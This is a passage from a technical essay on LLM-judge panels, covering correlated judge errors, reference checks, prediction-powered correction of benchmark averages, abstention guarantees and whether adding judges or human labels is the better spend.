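### Checking what the panel accepts

Zhou and Lin's rule flags a panel as high-risk if it meets three conditions on a labelled sample of false claims:

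1. The average correlation between judges' misses is above 0.15.
2. The false-consensus lift is above 1.5.
3. The excess is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.05). To test this, a program shuffles each judge's misses among the false claims 3,000 times and counts how often the shuffled panel has at least as many unanimous misses as the real one.

If the rule flags the panel, the same three judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a reference text. A claim passes only if the majority accepts it again. Rejections stand, so this policy can't let through any false claim that the panel had already rejected. If the rule does not flag the panel, all its original verdicts stand.

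Over ten random splits, the researchers estimated the risk on half of the claims and tested the policy on the other half. It flagged the panel every time for both kinds of false claim. The references came from the benchmark, so they were correct and relevant.

| Policy | False numbers accepted | True claims accepted | False names accepted | True claims accepted | Claims checked (numbers, names) |
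|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% | None |
| Check disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% | 47%, 34% |
| Check accepted claims | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% | 50%, 38% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on took nearly as many references as checking accepted claims, and it missed every false claim the judges had unanimously accepted. It did recover true claims that the majority had rejected, which checking only accepted claims can't do.

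These references made the task easy because each one directly contradicted the altered word or number. SciFact is harder. Checking accepted claims against the full abstract of the relevant paper cut false acceptances from 21.1% to 1.6%, but also cut acceptances of true claims from 59.5% to 50.5%. The researchers then replaced the correct abstracts with sentences from a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for only 30% to 44% of the false claims. False acceptances stayed at about 2%, but acceptances of true claims fell to between 30% and 33%. With poor references, the judges apparently rejected most claims that the text did not support, whether true or false.

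As a negative control, Zhou and Lin made true claims false by adding an obvious contradiction, such as an impossible order of dates. The judges could spot these without a source, and the rule flagged the panel in none of the ten splits. Keeping the panel's verdicts avoided the need for references on 28% of the claims and raised false acceptances only from 0.9% to 1.3%. Checking every claim against a reference would have raised them to 13.8%, because the references did not mention the added contradictions and the judges often treated the claims as consistent with the references.

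The warning rule decides only whether to turn checking on. Whenever it flagged a panel, the results were identical to those of a team that always checks accepted claims. Zhou and Lin also state several limits:

- The rule gives no guarantee about the error rate of a panel that it does not flag.
- It reliably cleared the panel only on the artificial control, so the study does not show when a panel can go unchecked on real claims.
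- The experiments cover short true-or-false claims and open models.
- A panel needs retesting when the claims change. If all the false claims switched from the control's contradictions to changed numbers, a panel still marked as safe would accept 43% of them. When only a tenth of the false claims switched to swapped names, a retest on 95 labelled false claims noticed in three of ten trials.

### Why more cases do not fix a benchmark score

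Benchmarks usually report an average over many cases. Random mistakes in either direction partly cancel in that average, but a shared tendency to approve raises it. For example, if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a panel passes 96% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, the panel's pass rate is 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 79.2%, which is 9.2 points too high. With 10,000 cases, the 95% interval is about 78.4% to 80.0%. More cases would narrow the interval without reducing the 9.2-point error.

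Judges that share a prompt could all pick up the same bias from its examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that using mostly "yes" examples in a judge's prompt inflated a model's measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect. The examples in a shared prompt should therefore be balanced between "yes" and "no".

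In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that true scores generally can't be determined without gold labels, however many judges and cases there are. The ranking of models can be recovered if answers are simply right or wrong, a judge has the same error rates for every model, and it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. With three or more score levels, even the ranking generally can't be recovered without further assumptions.

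Error rates often differ between models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets five others right and B gets ten. A therefore differs from the key on five questions and B on ten, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%, even though B is the better model.

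### Correcting an average with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can reveal the bias, which we can then subtract. This is prediction-powered inference:

estimate = panel's average on unlabelled cases + average of (human verdict − panel verdict) on labelled cases

Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 answers above, and the panel passes 79.2% of the other 9,500. Among the 500, the panel passes 58 answers that people mark as wrong and fails 15 that people mark as right. The correction is (15 − 58)/500 = −8.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 70.6%, close to the true 70%.

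The estimate has two sources of random error:

variance = Var(panel verdict)/9,500 + Var(human verdict − panel verdict)/500

This gives a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.0 from the 500 human labels alone. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled cases, so running the panel on more answers would barely narrow the interval.

A refinement gives the panel's verdicts less weight when they track the human ones poorly. With the best weight, about 0.68 here, the 500 labels are as informative as about 800. The method can do badly with very few labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 in its software.

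Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining a judge's verdicts with a random sample of gold labels can multiply the sample's effective size by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then at most double the sample's effective size, however many cases it grades.

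That condition is easy to meet by accident, because a judge that passed every answer would agree with the gold labels exactly as often as the model is right. Both judges in the second version of FACTS Grounding were less accurate than such a judge would have been on the responses used to test them. The limit also applies to a panel's majority verdict.

Larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than answering, or when the judge is much stronger than the model it grades. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

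### Fourteen judges that approve too readily

In Jain, Ahmed and colleagues' *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Every judge missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy still looked high.

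The researchers compared ways to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. After they repaired many unreadable replies, the estimates from a majority vote were off by up to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever four of the 14 judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. This rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while the majority vote caught 19.2%.

Their regression corrects the estimates without trying to identify each bad item. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a judge should pass

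pass rate = g × (share of valid items it passes) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid items it passes)

Suppose labelled data show that a judge passes 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. If it passes 93.9% of a new model's feedback, solving for g, the share of that feedback that is valid, gives 90%. But an error of one percentage point in the 93.9% would change g by almost five points, because the judge's pass rates for valid and invalid items are only 21 points apart. The regression therefore fits all 14 judges and all 14 models together, while keeping its estimates close to the human labels.

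Without human labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. It matched the veto when it had labels for one model's feedback, and with labels for five models, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. Comparing that average with the veto's 2.8 points overstates the regression's advantage, because 2.8 was the veto's worst error over six models. The veto also needed human labels, which were used to choose its threshold of four.

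Unlike prediction-powered inference, the regression needs no labels for the new model, but it assumes that each judge's error rates carry over from the old models. It also needs about 1,000 labels for each old model, and labelling five of them took an estimated 200 hours. That effort makes sense for a team that will evaluate many new models on the same task, but for a single model, labelling a sample of its own outputs is simpler and safer.

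### Verdicts with a guarantee

Correcting an average does not tell us which individual verdicts to trust. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge abstain and guarantee how often its remaining verdicts agree with people:

1. Estimate the judge's confidence. The researchers prompt it up to five times, with examples labelled by different people, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer.
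2. Take a few hundred cases with human labels. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, compute an upper confidence limit on how often the judge disagrees with people above that threshold.
3. Lower the threshold until this limit exceeds the allowed rate α, and keep the last threshold that passed.
4. Pass less confident cases to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, give no verdict.

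With probability at least 1 − δ, the verdicts the system gives will then agree with people at least 1 − α of the time on new cases from the same source. On Chatbot Arena conversations, the researchers used 500 labels, a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1. The system gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. The guarantee formally requires the calibration cases to be like the new ones, but the system also met its targets when the new cases came from different chatbots.

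The same procedure works with a panel if we use the size of the majority as the confidence. The upper limit on the error rate for unanimous verdicts in the nine-judge study is about 11.5%. Even these verdicts would miss a 90% target, so every case would need another check. Human labels can thus show how common shared mistakes are, but we can't tell from the guarantee which accepted verdicts contain them.

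*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the method assumes disagreement with people becomes less likely as confidence rises, which may not be true. Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can bias a benchmark if judges abstain more often on some models' answers than on others'.

Some of a panel's mistakes can be flagged without labels. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compute a risk score from three measures: the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much verdicts change when the answer order or rubric changes. On Chatbot Arena, the majority was wrong on 34.3% of all cases, but on 19.5% of the half that the score rated safest. The score also helped find errors on which most judges agreed. It can't detect a mistake that every judge makes confidently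 under every rubric wording and answer order.

### References, tests and human review

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| References | Claims that contradict a source | Claims the source does not cover, and faults in reasoning |
| Running tests | Programs that fail on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs, and qualities no test measures |
| Human review | Any mistake a reviewer can recognise | Mistakes that people also make, and cases outside the sample |

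Judges given a reference still have to read it, so their errors can remain correlated. On SciFact, the correlation between the three judges' misses was 0.31 without references and 0.11 with full abstracts, though no false claim got past all three. A test result doesn't depend on a judge's reading, and the test may also need little enough compute to run before any judge.

When Shu replaced one of seven judges with test results, the tests could change only the closest verdicts. But if the tests are sound, one failed test proves a program is wrong, so it should overrule even a unanimous panel. Passing a few tests is weaker evidence and should not overrule the judges in the same way.

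Human reviewers should check a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the disagreements. A small audit can rule out only fairly high error rates. If reviewers find no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

### A sixth judge, or something else

Suppose five judges grade 100,000 cases with two possible labels. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are correlated at φ = 0.4. Adding a sixth judge of the same quality would not improve the majority's accuracy. Adding two such judges would take 200,000 more calls and, under the beta-binomial model, produce about 400 more correct verdicts.

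Human reviewers could correct as many verdicts as the two extra judges, about 400, by checking about 900 of the cases that split three to two, where the majority is wrong 45% of the time. If the reviewers are always right, this is cheaper than adding the judges when one review costs less than about 220 judge calls. Unanimous verdicts are wrong less often, so correcting 400 of them would take about 2,600 reviews, and each review would have to cost less than about 77 calls. The two extra judges can't correct any unanimous verdicts, because their votes can't outnumber the original five.

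If reliable references exist and false acceptances are costly, checking accepted claims can be a better use of the money. In Zhou and Lin's data, where half the claims were false, it took about 2.4 references to stop one false number and 6.4 to stop one false name. On the negative control it took well over 100, so a team should measure how often the panel accepts false claims before paying to check every accepted claim.

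For estimating a benchmark average, collecting labels should usually come before adding a sixth judge. In the example above, 500 labels removed most of a 9-point bias that more judges of the same kind would not have fixed. Another judge is worth considering if audits find few unanimous errors and the candidate is often right in close cases that the current panel gets wrong.
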